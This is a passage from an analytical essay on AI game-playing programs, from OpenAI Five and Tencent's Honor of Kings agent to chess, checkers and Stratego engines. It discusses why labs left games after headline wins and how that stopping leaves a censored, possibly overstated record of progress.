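Berner and colleagues published their Dota 2 paper on 13 December 2019, after a project that had lasted ten months. Much of the paper uses the game to test training methods. In one set of experiments, they delayed sending game data to the network and found that even a few minutes' delay slowed learning badly. DeepMind had used Go in a similar way after it left competitive play.

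Berner and colleagues believed the program would have become stronger without the scripts, but saw no reason to remove them because it was already superhuman. They don't give a similar reason for leaving the hero pool unchanged.

OpenAI's exit from Dota 2 is therefore best dated to the spring or summer of 2019. Its Dota work did continue for some months, as announced, but didn't bring the version it tested any closer to the game professionals play.

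### Tencent and Honor of Kings

Tencent took up the problem in Honor of Kings, a game it publishes. Like Dota 2, it is a multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA). The aim is much the same, but people play it on phones and matches are shorter.

Tencent's researchers started with one-on-one matches. *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a system that used 48 GPUs and 18,000 processor cores to train each hero, and gained the equivalent of about 500 years of human play per day. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extended the work to teams of five and a pool of 40 of the game's 101 heroes.

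The researchers first tried OpenAI's approach, picking heroes at random from the whole pool for each training game. This worked with 20 heroes, but with 40 the program was still 400 Elo points below their target after 480 hours. That result fits OpenAI's experience with 25 heroes much better than it fits the small test with 80.

They dealt with this by starting with easier tasks. They divided the 40 heroes into four groups of ten, then split each group into two fixed teams of about equal strength, based on records of human games. They trained a separate network on each pairing. Since the line-ups never changed, each of these "teachers" only had to learn to play ten heroes well.

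Next they trained a single larger network, the "student", to copy all four teachers. The student played the teachers' match-ups itself, and training adjusted it to make this quantity small in the situations it met:

−Σ (teacher's probability × log of student's probability) + Σ (teacher's forecast − student's forecast)²

The first sum covers the possible actions and trains the student to match the teacher's choices. The second covers forecasts of five kinds of reward, such as gaining resources, destroying buildings and winning the game. After two days the student was almost as good as its teachers. The researchers waited until then to let it play with random line-ups from all 40 heroes, and it reached the target level after another six days.

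The whole process took 336 hours on 320 GPUs, or about 12 GPU-years. OpenAI Five used at least 480 GPU-years over its 180 days of training, counting the chips that played the games as well as those that updated the network. The games and chips differ too much for an exact comparison, and OpenAI was also working out its methods along the way. Still, the result suggests that the obstacle at 25 heroes had a lot to do with the order in which the program learned, and that more computing power wasn't the only way past it.

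Drafting from 40 heroes involves 213,610,453,056 possible match-ups, too many to check one by one. Tencent's program looked ahead through promising picks much as AlphaGo Zero looked ahead through moves. One network, trained on 30 million samples from the program's games against itself, predicted which completed line-up would win. A second network estimated the value of an unfinished draft, so the search didn't have to complete every draft. In trials of 1,000 matches, teams drafted this way won 86% of games against random teams and 68% against teams of the heroes with the highest win rates.

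### How strong was Tencent's program?

Tencent tested its program more thoroughly than OpenAI or DeepMind had tested theirs. The program played professional teams every week between February and April 2020, and Tencent encouraged the teams to choose their best heroes and try different strategies. The program won 40 of 42 matches. An earlier version with 20 heroes had won all 30 of its matches.

Tencent also put the program into the public game for five days in May 2020, where only players at about the highest rank could play it, as often as they liked. Those who beat it earned rewards and an honorary title. The program won 627,280 of 642,047 matches (97.7%). Its reaction time averaged 193 milliseconds, and it performed about 80 actions a minute, the same as top players.

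Professionals had ten weeks of matches to adapt, far more time than OG had, and still won only twice, which is strong evidence that the program was better than professionals on average. The public result is harder to interpret because an average over 642,047 matches could hide a few teams that had found a reliable way to win. One team in OpenAI's Arena won ten games in a row, and the program's overall win rate was still above 99%.

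Human players in the tests also still had to choose from the program's 40 heroes, although they could use any item or ability once a match began. Tencent had widened the pool from OpenAI's 15% of all heroes to about 40%. The 2020 paper said that training on the complete pool was under way, but *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) still gives the number of heroes as 40.

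Tencent had practical uses for its AI. Its researchers built a tool to test whether changes to a hero would make the game unfair, added weaker versions of the AI to the game as opponents, and developed a version that takes over when a player loses their connection. OpenAI had no such use for Dota 2, which belongs to Valve.

### Has anyone gone back to Dota 2?

Apparently no one has built a Dota 2 program that matches OpenAI Five, let alone one that plays all the heroes. The 2025 review still compares Tencent's work with OpenAI Five, which played 17 heroes. Tencent's researchers expected their methods to carry over to other games of this kind, but for Dota 2 this is still a prediction.

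A successor would be hard to compare with OpenAI Five in any case. OpenAI published replays and a detailed account of its method, but not the trained network. Even if testers had the network, they would have to use the April 2019 version of Dota 2 or put OpenAI Five at a disadvantage by running it on a version it wasn't trained on, as OpenAI did with the August 2018 program in its own comparison.

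The most prominent plan for a new match involves League of Legends, another game with two teams of five. On 25 November 2025, Elon Musk proposed a 2026 match between the best human team and Grok 5, a general AI model from his company xAI. T1, the reigning world champions, accepted, and a co-founder of Riot Games, the game's publisher, replied that he wanted to discuss it, according to Sheep Esports (2025).

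Musk's terms would remove one advantage that OpenAI Five always had. VnExpress' *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok* reports that Grok 5 would see the game only through a camera pointed at a monitor, and would have to react and click no faster than a person. Musk also said the model was designed to play any game by reading the instructions and experimenting, which would make it very different from OpenAI Five, which practised one game for 45,000 years. He set no date for the match, and no result seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

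## Why do labs stop at the headline result, and is that a mistake?

Neither DeepMind nor OpenAI said much about why it stopped. DeepMind wrote one paragraph about leaving Go in 2017, Silver said of StarCraft II that the lab "may rest", and OpenAI promised more work on Dota when it retired OpenAI Five. Outsiders have guessed at the reasons, and some of their guesses contradict each other.

### What the labs said

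Both labs described games as a means to something else. Hassabis and Silver wrote in 2017 that AlphaGo's researchers would "throw their energy into the next set of grand challenges", so DeepMind wanted both the people and the methods for other work. In 2018 Hassabis told VentureBeat that games were "a very convenient proving ground" for algorithms that would later work on real problems.

In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), Hassabis says he knew the moment AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol that the technology was ready for the lab's "real goal" of speeding up science. The decision may have been less clear-cut than he suggests, because DeepMind kept AlphaGo in competition for another 14 months and worked on StarCraft II until late 2019.

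OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* (July 2018) describes a cycle of developing a new learning algorithm, scaling it up until it solves hard simulated tasks, and then applying the system to the real world. OpenAI called repeating this cycle its primary route towards general AI. Games belong to the middle stage, and the plan doesn't require OpenAI to finish its work on any game. In January 2022 a spokesperson told VentureBeat that OpenAI wasn't using games as benchmarks "as much anymore" as it moved into other areas, including language.

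None of these statements mentions cost, game updates or publicity. Those explanations come from outside, or from looking at what the labs did.

### What outsiders infer

Cost is the obvious possible reason labs stop. VentureBeat repeats a report that DeepMind spent $35 million training one version of AlphaGo. Updates to the maps, heroes and rules of StarCraft II and Dota 2 also keep making trained agents obsolete.

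Cost was probably one reason labs stopped, but a smaller one than it seems. In Dota 2, OpenAI stopped training Rerun while it was still improving, even though it was far cheaper to train than OpenAI Five had been. This suggests that money wasn't the main obstacle. Game updates can't explain why labs left Go, because its rules don't change.

Publicity is the more cynical explanation. François Chollet, then a Google engineer, argued in an interview quoted by VentureBeat that researchers would do something else if the public weren't interested in "these flashy 'milestones'". Mike Cook, an AI researcher at Queen Mary University of London, told VentureBeat that a milestone game needs a clear point at which you can say you've beaten it, some recognition among people who don't play games, and a feeling that beating it means something. A lab can get all the publicity these offer from its first big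 win. After that, a stronger program earns no new headlines, and a defeat would bring bad press.

Labs do have an incentive to stop after a win, but OpenAI and DeepMind were still willing to risk losing in public. After OpenAI Five beat OG, OpenAI let anyone play it for four days, and it lost 42 games. DeepMind let convention visitors play AlphaStar days after the *Nature* paper. But neither lab arranged a long rematch against professionals who had time to prepare, the test that could have changed the verdict.

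Guesses about motive are especially shaky for AlphaStar, because two posts infer conflicting private intentions from the same public result. *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress*, the post that accused DeepMind of giving up, treats the announcement as an attempt to claim victory. *Hooray for stepping out of the limelight*, written after the release of GPT-4, suggests that DeepMind deliberately gave AlphaStar less publicity than it could have, to avoid making powerful AI look attractive.

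A last possibility is that the labs had little left to learn. Chollet argues that a program can reach superhuman level in any game if its developers can generate a dense enough sample of situations and train a flexible enough network on it, and that researchers had known this for some time. Later work on Go only partly supports this. The ring attack fits it well, since KataGo failed in situations that its training had barely covered. But several of Wu's improvements to KataGo's training would work in many other games, and nobody knew about them or the ring weakness in 2017. People learned these things by experimenting with programs they could inspect and modify, and extra playing strength was often a by-product.

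### Where the methods went

If games were a means, some of the methods should turn up elsewhere. The best-documented case at DeepMind runs from AlphaGo Zero to mathematics. AlphaZero dropped the parts of the program that were specific to Go, and MuZero learned to play without being given the rules. AlphaProof then combined AlphaZero's learning and search with language models to prove mathematical statements. AlphaZero's method suits formal mathematics because it needs a set of legal moves and a reliable way to judge the final result. Each step of a proof can serve as a move, and a computer can check whether the finished proof is valid. Together with a geometry program, AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Hassabis calls AlphaProof the "most direct descendant" of AlphaGo's architecture.

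Hassabis's other examples are less clearly connected to AlphaGo. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that looks for better algorithms, found a new way to multiply matrices. Hassabis compares its search through computer code to AlphaGo's search for moves, but that similarity doesn't establish that AlphaEvolve was developed from AlphaGo. He also writes that a version of Gemini, Google's general AI model, won gold at the 2025 Olympiad with an approach "inspired by AlphaGo", but he doesn't say which parts it borrowed.

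AlphaFold, the most valuable item on the list, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and earned Hassabis and John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) says that AlphaFold "applied these foundations" from DeepMind's work on games. But AlphaFold 2 learned mainly from protein structures that scientists had already worked out, without an opponent, self-play or a search through moves. AlphaGo may well have given DeepMind the confidence, money and staff to attempt the problem, but that is different from sharing an algorithm.

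OpenAI's clearest reuse of its Dota 2 work was in robotics. For Dota 2 it had built Rapid, a system for running one learning algorithm across thousands of processors. It used the same algorithm and training code to teach a robotic hand, called Dactyl, to turn a block to a requested position. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), the technical paper on Dactyl, confirms that both projects used Rapid. The network's design and settings were different from those used for Dota 2.

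Dactyl trained entirely in simulation, gathering about a hundred years of experience in 50 hours on 8 GPUs and 6,144 processor cores. OpenAI varied the friction, the object's appearance and other properties between simulated runs, so that the real hand would be like another variation of the simulation. With motion sensors tracking the block, the physical hand typically managed 13 successful turns in a trial capped at 50, while a version trained without the variations typically managed none. By the time Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, told MIT Technology Review that she wouldn't have imagined OpenAI could make it work, OpenAI had moved the hand on to the Rubik's Cube (*A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube*).

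Leaving a game frees people and computers for other work, but a lab can reuse what it learned from a game while still working on it. OpenAI announced Dactyl on 30 July 2018, more than eight months before the match with OG, so it had applied its Dota method to robotics while the Dota project was still growing.

### Was leaving a mistake?

The case for moving on from games is strong. Another 300 Elo points in Go would have helped almost nobody outside Go, whereas DeepMind's AlphaFold database of protein structures covers 200 million proteins, and Hassabis reports that more than 3 million researchers use it. AlphaFold may owe little to AlphaGo's algorithms, but it needed some of the same scarce resources, especially good researchers and a lot of computing power. Richard Socher, a former chief scientist at Salesforce, told VentureBeat that game-playing systems hadn't really created value outside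 their games.

A big lab also has less of an advantage once it has shown that a method works. DeepMind wrote in 2017 that it hoped other developers would "pick up the baton", and in Go they did. One person at a trading firm, and later volunteers, did the work so well that it's hard to argue DeepMind should have kept a team on it.

The Go programmer Anders Kierulf called DeepMind's reason for retiring AlphaGo "rubbish" on the day of the announcement (Kierulf 2017, *Highest Possible Pinnacle?*). He asked whether AlphaGo could repeat its 60 straight wins without the points White normally gets for moving second, or win while giving its opponents handicap stones. DeepMind said the program used a tenth of the computing power of the previous year's version, and Kierulf asked whether that could be cut by another factor of ten, a hundred or a thousand. He didn't object to work on medicine or self-driving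 cars, but he argued that improvements to a learning algorithm are much harder to test there than in Go, where games produce a clear result and unlimited data.

He was right that much remained to measure, as KataGo's faster training and the 2026 handicap match later showed. But he was too pessimistic about the testbed, which DeepMind kept using for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero even though public competition ended.

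Leaving Go was probably the right decision, then, and the same argument largely applies to StarCraft II and Dota 2. It applies less well there because outsiders had no AlphaStar or OpenAI Five network to start from, and apparently nobody has taken up full Dota 2. Releasing the networks might have helped people cheat online, but the labs could have held a few weeks of supervised rematches for a small fraction of what training had cost. Not holding them looks like a mistake, and so does describing the work as more complete than it was.

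That description has become stronger over time. Moufarek and Bolton write that DeepMind had already shown that AI "could master any game" if it trained for long enough towards a well-defined goal. They had just cited AlphaStar's Grandmaster rank, which still left dozens of people above it. The claim may be true, but AlphaStar didn't demonstrate it.

### Were games poor measures from the start?

Other critics think the labs chose the wrong benchmarks, which makes the question of when to stop much less important. Socher complains that people assume whatever is hard for humans is hard for computers. Noam Brown, then a researcher at Meta, gave VentureBeat the example of Counter-Strike. The shooting game involves teamwork, planning and hidden information, so it sounds very difficult, yet simple programs have long beaten people at it through fast reflexes and accurate aim. Players objected to AlphaStar's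 early wins on similar grounds. Brown thinks a game is a good benchmark only if it demands skills that are harder for machines than for people, such as communicating and adapting quickly.

Luca Weihs of the Allen Institute for AI valued games as places to experiment but thought they were too simple and abstract to be good benchmarks. He pointed out that even the best game-playing systems adapted poorly to new environments. Bryan Catanzaro of Nvidia, which sells gaming hardware, defended games as "clearly defined sandboxes" for building agents that might later be useful elsewhere.

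These criticisms are good reasons not to treat a win at Go as a measure of general intelligence, but they don't apply to using a game to record how far and how fast a program's skill at that one task rises. Chollet himself proposed a game-like alternative, ARC, in which a system must work out each puzzle's rule from a few examples. VentureBeat reported in 2022 that most AI techniques could make no progress on it, but that is out of date. The current version, ARC-AGI-3, places agents in unfamiliar interactive environments, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*. Unlike AlphaGo's matches, which measured skill at an existing game, it measures how well an agent adapts to a new one.

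### What the labs want from games now

Google DeepMind, as the lab has been called since 2023, has returned to games in several ways but has not resumed the old measurements. Its agents are now general AI models, and it mostly tests whether they can handle many games or very long tasks.

Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) presents its agent as an "interactive gaming companion". The agent is a small Gemini model with extra training on gameplay that sees the screen, uses a keyboard and mouse, and follows instructions across a range of 3D games. The SIMA Team measured the share of set tasks, such as gathering wood, that it completed. Its success rate was roughly double its predecessor's and close to that of experienced players of the same games. Gemini models without the extra training completed only 3% to 7% of the tasks.

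Such scores don't show where SIMA 2 falls within the range of human skill, the way a rating does for a Go program. Some tasks had time limits as short as three seconds, which people often missed because of slow connections or a moment's inattention. In two games that SIMA 2 hadn't trained on, the team compared it with people new to the games, who completed 19% and 32% of a sample of tasks on their first attempt. The team warns against reading too much into direct comparisons, because people tended to run out of time, whereas the agent explored badly.

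Game Arena, run by Google DeepMind and Google's data science competition platform, Kaggle, looks more like the old contests. Language models play each other, and in chess every pair plays over a hundred games. When it launched in August 2025, Google acknowledged in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* that AlphaZero would beat every leading language model "without a doubt". Chess.com's *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?*, published at the time, put many of them at amateur level.

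Game Arena's appeal is that the test gets harder as the models improve. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, say this stops scores from bunching at the top, as they do on fixed tests. It also removes the natural stopping point, since each new model is a new opponent. But the ratings only compare models in the pool with each other. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, reported that two Gemini models led the chess table, which ranked them among language models but did not measure how far they were from AlphaZero or a grandmaster. Google planned to add Go, but the platform's 2026 technical report covers chess, poker and Werewolf, a party game of bluffing that the lab also uses to study deception.

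Keeping such a table current takes many matches, because the number of pairings grows much faster than the number of models. Lanctot (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, warns that a one-time game benchmark becomes outdated, and tests a scheduler that prioritizes matches between models whose relative order is still uncertain. Across ten games, it needed about 62% fewer matches.

The closest thing to a return to StarCraft comes from outside the labs. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) tests language models' programming by giving them an hour to write a program that plays the original StarCraft with its Brood War expansion. Programs written by the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, won 7% of their games against three of the strongest human-written ones.

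Google DeepMind used Minecraft in a similar way. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four general coding agents the single goal of killing the dragon at the end of the game. The agents wrote 2,783 short programs, died 605 times and succeeded after 27 hours. People typically take 45 hours to finish the main story, and the record for a random world is under seven minutes. Neither time is a fair comparison, because the agents played as a team, on Easy difficulty, through code. Faldor and colleagues care more that the task resembles long software projects, which also need planning and coordination. One successful run also doesn't show how often the agents would succeed.

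The EVE Online partnership departs furthest from the old format. According to PocketGamer.biz's *Eve Online studio CCP rebrands to Fenris Creations* (2026), Google took a minority stake in the game's developer in May. Thousands of players have shared EVE's single universe since 2003, trading, forming alliances and fighting wars. Moufarek and Bolton want to use it to study agents that keep learning without forgetting, remember over long periods, plan over months or years, and deal with many others at once. The research starts in an offline copy, away from live players. EVE has no final victory, so no agent can win it as AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, and Google DeepMind will have to decide what counts as a result.

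## What does the record look like in games where measurement went on?

In chess, checkers and Stratego, people kept testing after a famous result, and in each game they answered a question that the big labs left open. Chess ratings show how much programs can improve after passing the best humans. In checkers, researchers worked out the result of perfect play. In Stratego, a later program showed how much room for improvement remained when DeepMind stopped.

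### Chess after Deep Blue

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. IBM then retired it without a rematch. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) points out that the win doesn't show Deep Blue was the stronger player overall.

The record of computer chess continued because it had never depended on IBM. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) had been running games between chess programs on ordinary computers and publishing the ratings since the 1980s. In 2000 it used games against people to tie its scale to human ratings. The programs played at the slow pace of a human tournament. *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12* (2020) gives the time limit as two hours for the first 40 moves and an hour for every 20 after that.

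These programs led the SSDF list at the end of each year shown:

| Year | Program | Hardware | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | HIARCS 6.0 | Pentium, 200 MHz | 2,418 |
| 2000 | Fritz 6.0 | AMD K6-2, 450 MHz | 2,607 |
| 2003 | Shredder 7.04 | Athlon, 1.2 GHz | 2,791 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | Athlon, 1.2 GHz | 2,902 |
| 2008 | Deep Rybka 3 | Intel Q6600, four cores, 2.4 GHz | 3,238 |
| 2013 | Komodo 5.1 | Intel Q6600 | 3,241 |
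| 2016 | Komodo 9.1 | Intel Q6600 | 3,366 |
| 2018 | Stockfish 9 | AMD 1800X, eight cores, 3.6 GHz | 3,502 |
| 2020 | Stockfish 12 | AMD 1800X | 3,573 |
| 2023 | Leela Chess Zero 0.29 | Nvidia RTX 3060 Ti graphics card | 3,586 |

Deep Blue ran on special hardware and never appeared on the list. Programs that people could run at home took another nine years to pass the highest human rating at the time, Kasparov's 2,851, so AI Impacts dates superhuman chess to 2006. It counts about 49 years from the first beginner-level program, in 1957, to that point, and about 11 more to the best level when it was writing in 2020. But 2006 to 2020 is 14 years. Over those 14 years the top rating rose by about 650 points, nearly a third of the distance between a beginner and the best human ever rated.

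Faster computers account for some of the rise. The top rating rose 303 points in 2008 alone, when the SSDF moved to four-core machines and a new version of Rybka came out. The next change of computer, from Intel to AMD, added much less. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-05* (2022) includes five programs rated on both machines, and their ratings were 26 to 103 points higher on the AMD, or about 60 on average. On the Intel machine, Stockfish 9 was 245 points above Deep Rybka 4, the leader in 2011. Better software therefore explains most of the progress in those years, which the SSDF could show because it had kept the old programs and computers.

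The highest rating among chess programs barely moved between 2008 and 2013, then rose 125 points on the same hardware in the next three years. Someone who stopped looking in 2013 could easily have decided that the programs were close to their ceiling.

The list flattened again after 2020, rising only 13 points in three years, and this time the reason is less clear. Most experts expect perfect chess to end in a draw. As programs get closer to perfect play, they draw more games, which narrows the gaps between their ratings even if one makes clearly fewer mistakes. So the ratings could level off because programs have stopped improving much or because game results no longer show their improvement.

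### Chess after AlphaZero

In December 2017, DeepMind reported that AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish 8, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, in a 100-game match with 28 wins and 72 draws. As with Deep Blue and DeepMind's Go programs, outsiders had no copy to test.

Volunteers rebuilt the method as Leela Chess Zero, which eventually topped the SSDF list. Stockfish's developers kept their program's fast search and in 2020 added a small neural network to evaluate positions. *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31* (Sandin, 2023), the SSDF's last list, posted on the day the project closed, put Leela at 3,586 points and Stockfish 16 at 3,582, a gap well within the margins of error of 28 to 50 points. Seven months earlier, *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) had reported Leela as the first program above 3,600, but Leela's rating fell as it played more games.

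Leela and Stockfish are hard to compare fairly because Leela runs mainly on graphics cards and Stockfish on ordinary processors. Schröder notes in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* that Stockfish won the last six finals between them at TCEC, a long-running tournament for chess programs, and asks which had the better hardware. Stockfish could use 512 processor threads and Leela eight graphics cards, and there is no agreed way to convert between them.

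Stockfish probably passed AlphaZero within a few years. AlphaZero's 64% score against Stockfish 8 corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points. On the SSDF list of May 2022, Stockfish 13 was 101 points above Stockfish 9, which was already stronger than Stockfish 8. This estimate is rough because the match and the list used different hardware and time limits. The comparison is possible only because Stockfish was a public program that testers could keep using.

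No single list covers the whole period to 2026. The largest current one is CCRL. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) credits six active testers, who adjust the time limits so that results from different computers correspond to those from an Intel i7-4770K processor. In May 2026, CCRL (2026) rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3,792 in fast games, with two minutes per player plus one second per move. That list drew on almost two million games between 2,782 programs. The rating can't be compared with the SSDF's 3,586 because it comes from a separate rating pool.

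Tests between versions of the same program show that progress has continued. The Stockfish developers report that version 18 gained up to 46 points over version 17 and won four times as many pairs of games as it lost. Pohl (2026), who runs another independent rating list, fixes Stockfish 19 at 3,905 and rates everything else relative to it. He calls the unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks ratings stopped being realistic as human Elo once programs surpassed people. In late November, the best test version of Stockfish on his list was 15 points above version 19.

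New programs can also be measured against old versions of existing ones. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained an AlphaZero-style program from scratch in two and a half days on one computer with eight GPUs. To measure its strength, he played it against Stockfish 13, limiting how many positions Stockfish could examine. With 100,000 searches per move, his program reached 3,251 on a published scale that rates Stockfish at those limits.

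### Checkers and the ceiling

People exaggerated a computer's success at checkers (English draughts) long before they did so with Go. In 1963 a program by the computer scientist Arthur Samuel won one game against a capable player. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) reports that retellings inflated this result until people claimed computers had solved the game.

Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta began work on Chinook, a much stronger program, in 1989. In 1992 it narrowly lost a title match to Marion Tinsley, who had lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. Tinsley fell ill during the 1994 rematch, withdrew, and died eight months later. Chinook took the title and defended it against the grandmaster Don Lafferty with one win, one loss and 18 draws. IEEE Spectrum's *checkers solved* reports that Schaeffer then retired Chinook from competition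 and used it to help solve the game.

By 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any living player, and the work could naturally have stopped there, but nobody knew whether it had been better than Tinsley. If perfect play led to a draw, a perfect program would never lose, which would settle the question for Tinsley and any other human who could make mistakes.

Schaeffer and colleagues worked on the proof from both ends of the game. They first calculated the result of every position with one piece on the board, then two, then three. Each position could lead only to others with the same number of pieces or to ones they had already solved, so they could keep working backwards. By 2005 they had the exact result of all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer.

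They then searched forwards from the opening. One program kept track of which positions the proof still needed and sent them to about 50 computers, which tried to find a forced result, usually by playing on until they reached the database. Proving that a player can hold a draw requires only one good answer to each of the opponent's possible moves, so the forward search needed only roughly 10^14 of the game's 5 × 10^20 positions, or about one in five million.

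In 2007 the group announced that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. It had given up in 1996, after seven years spent on positions with up to eight pieces, because the rest was too hard. When it started again in 2001, newer computers repeated those seven years of work in a month.

No opponent can beat a checkers program that follows the proof, so the ceiling in checkers is known in that sense. But such a program might not have the highest possible rating. The proof covers only the positions needed to secure a draw, so it may not contain the winning reply if the opponent makes a losing mistake. A rating also depends on how often a player gets weaker opponents to make mistakes, which the proof doesn't address.

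### Stratego, before and after DeepNash

In Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces on a board and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden from the opponent until the piece fights, so players bluff and guess. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) presented DeepNash, DeepMind's program for the game. In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon, which put it third in the site's 2022 and all-time rankings. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight older programs.

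Perolat and colleagues claimed only that DeepNash had reached the level of human experts, though the word "mastering" in their paper's title suggests more. They described Gravon as by far the largest online Stratego site and said that some of the strongest players used it.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) gives a much less flattering account of that test. Most players had left Gravon, whose final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people, and DeepNash's opponents there were far below the top level. They also didn't know that they were playing a program, let alone one with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, where players did know this, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players who tried it.

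Sokota and colleagues had an interest in making DeepNash look weak because they had built a rival program, Ataraxos, but the championship result is hard to dismiss. They also gave their own program a tougher test against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who had spent more than 600 weeks at number one. He played 20 games over three weeks, with time to prepare between them. The researchers paid him extra for each win or draw and told him that Ataraxos would not adapt to his play. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. It then won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship.

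| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 42 wins in 50 games on Gravon | 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss against Niemeijer |
| Games at a world championship | 19 wins, 9 losses (2023) | 38 wins, 2 losses (2025) |
| Training games | About 5.5 billion | About 160 million |
| Estimated training cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |

The results would put Ataraxos about 380 Elo points ahead of DeepNash if the visitors at the two championships were equally strong, but they may not have been. Sokota and colleagues also warn that Elo works poorly in Stratego, where good players have to randomise and so lose more games to weaker ones. Still, DeepNash clearly fell well short of what a program could do, and not for lack of computing power. Ataraxos used better training methods and could search ahead during a game, which DeepNash did not do.

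Games against older programs would have hidden this difference. DeepNash and Ataraxos played five of the same older programs, and both won between 97% and 100% of their games against each. DeepNash's percentages were slightly higher. A test that easy can't distinguish a program that loses to leading humans from one that beats the best of them 15 to 1.

Sokota and colleagues asked DeepMind for a match between the two programs and offered to build anything needed for it. DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked. A closed program can become impossible to test even if its owner doesn't object.

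### What kept the measurements going

Chess, checkers and Stratego have stable rules, which make it easier to compare programs from different years. A chess program from 1997 can play one from 2026, while updates to StarCraft II and Dota 2 make such matches much harder. But someone still has to run the comparisons. The rules of Go are just as stable, and AlphaGo Zero's place in the record is still unclear. DeepNash's level was also unclear for a while after its headline result, even though Stratego hadn't changed.

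Measurement is much easier to keep up in games that need few people and little hardware. Two chess programs can play all night on a home computer, while every test of a Dota 2 program against professionals takes five of them at once. A video game's speed doesn't necessarily prevent measurement. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for a simple real-time strategy game in seven days on four GPUs. They then left it on the public one-on-one ladder for two months, where it ranked first in all ten weekly standings, and it beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. Go also needs few people and little hardware, which explains how volunteers could keep improving Go programs, but not why the famous ones dropped out of the record.

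Whether measurement continues depends most on whether somebody who wants to continue it has access to a strong program. Anyone can download Stockfish or Leela for chess, and KataGo has filled the same role in Go since DeepMind left. Neither StarCraft II nor Dota 2 has an open program of proven top strength. Outsiders don't always have to take over, since Chinook's own developers carried on with checkers.

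Go does worst on the last condition, a long-running rating list that no developer controls. Its main ratings come from KataGo's own project and use several separate scales, so no single series like the SSDF's shows the total improvement since 2017.

Even an independent list can't rate a program after its owner withdraws it. Battle.net's ladder was such a list for StarCraft II, but AlphaStar's rating there stopped changing once DeepMind no longer entered the program.

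## How does stopping at a win distort a record of progress?

When a lab leaves a game, it usually leaves a censored record, a series of measurements that ends before the quantity measured has stopped changing. The same thing happens in medicine. Some patients in a cancer study are still alive when it closes, so the researchers know only that those patients survived at least that long. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) explain in *Survival Analysis Part I* that these "right-censored" times underestimate the true ones. A rating from an unfinished project is likewise a minimum. OpenAI stopped training Rerun while it was still improving, so we know only that the method could reach at least Rerun's final strength.

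Censoring does little harm when its cause is unrelated to the outcome. The standard methods assume that patients who drop out have the same prospects as those who stay. If patients leave because they are getting worse, which statisticians call informative censoring, the ones who remain look healthier than patients in general, and Clark and colleagues warn that the standard methods are no longer valid.

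Game records probably have the same problem, because labs have tended to carry on after a loss and stop after a win. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) recounts that Deep Blue lost its first match against Kasparov 4–2 in 1996. IBM came back the next year, won by a single point and retired it. OpenAI Five lost both its games at The International in August 2018. OpenAI trained it for another eight months and retired it two days after it beat OG. These cases don't prove that the labs stopped because they won. The OG match was already the last public event planned for OpenAI Five, so OpenAI might have stopped after a loss too.

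Clinical trials show how stopping at a good result can distort an estimate. Many trials stop at a date or number of patients fixed in advance, which is unlikely to bias the result, according to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials. Researchers who keep checking the data and stop when the results look good may be stopping at a random extreme. If a drug does nothing, five checks at the usual 5% threshold raise the chance of a false success to about 19%.

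Stopping a trial early can considerably exaggerate a drug's benefit. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials of drugs whose true benefit they had set. Each trial had one early check, and 47,174 trials had results good enough to stop there. In 89% of those, the drug looked better than it was. The typical stopped trial showed a 55% reduction in risk, while the typical true reduction was 39%. But the drug was actually harmful in fewer than 1% of the stopped trials, so the error was usually in the size of the benefit rather than its existence.

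A headline win probably works in a similar way. A program that beats a champion is almost certainly very strong, but if the lab stops there, the record can overstate how strong the program was that day. It also understates how strong programs could become, because the later years are missing. The overstatement is probably small for AlphaGo and OpenAI Five, which had many other wins, and larger for Deep Blue.

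### What an exit does to the record

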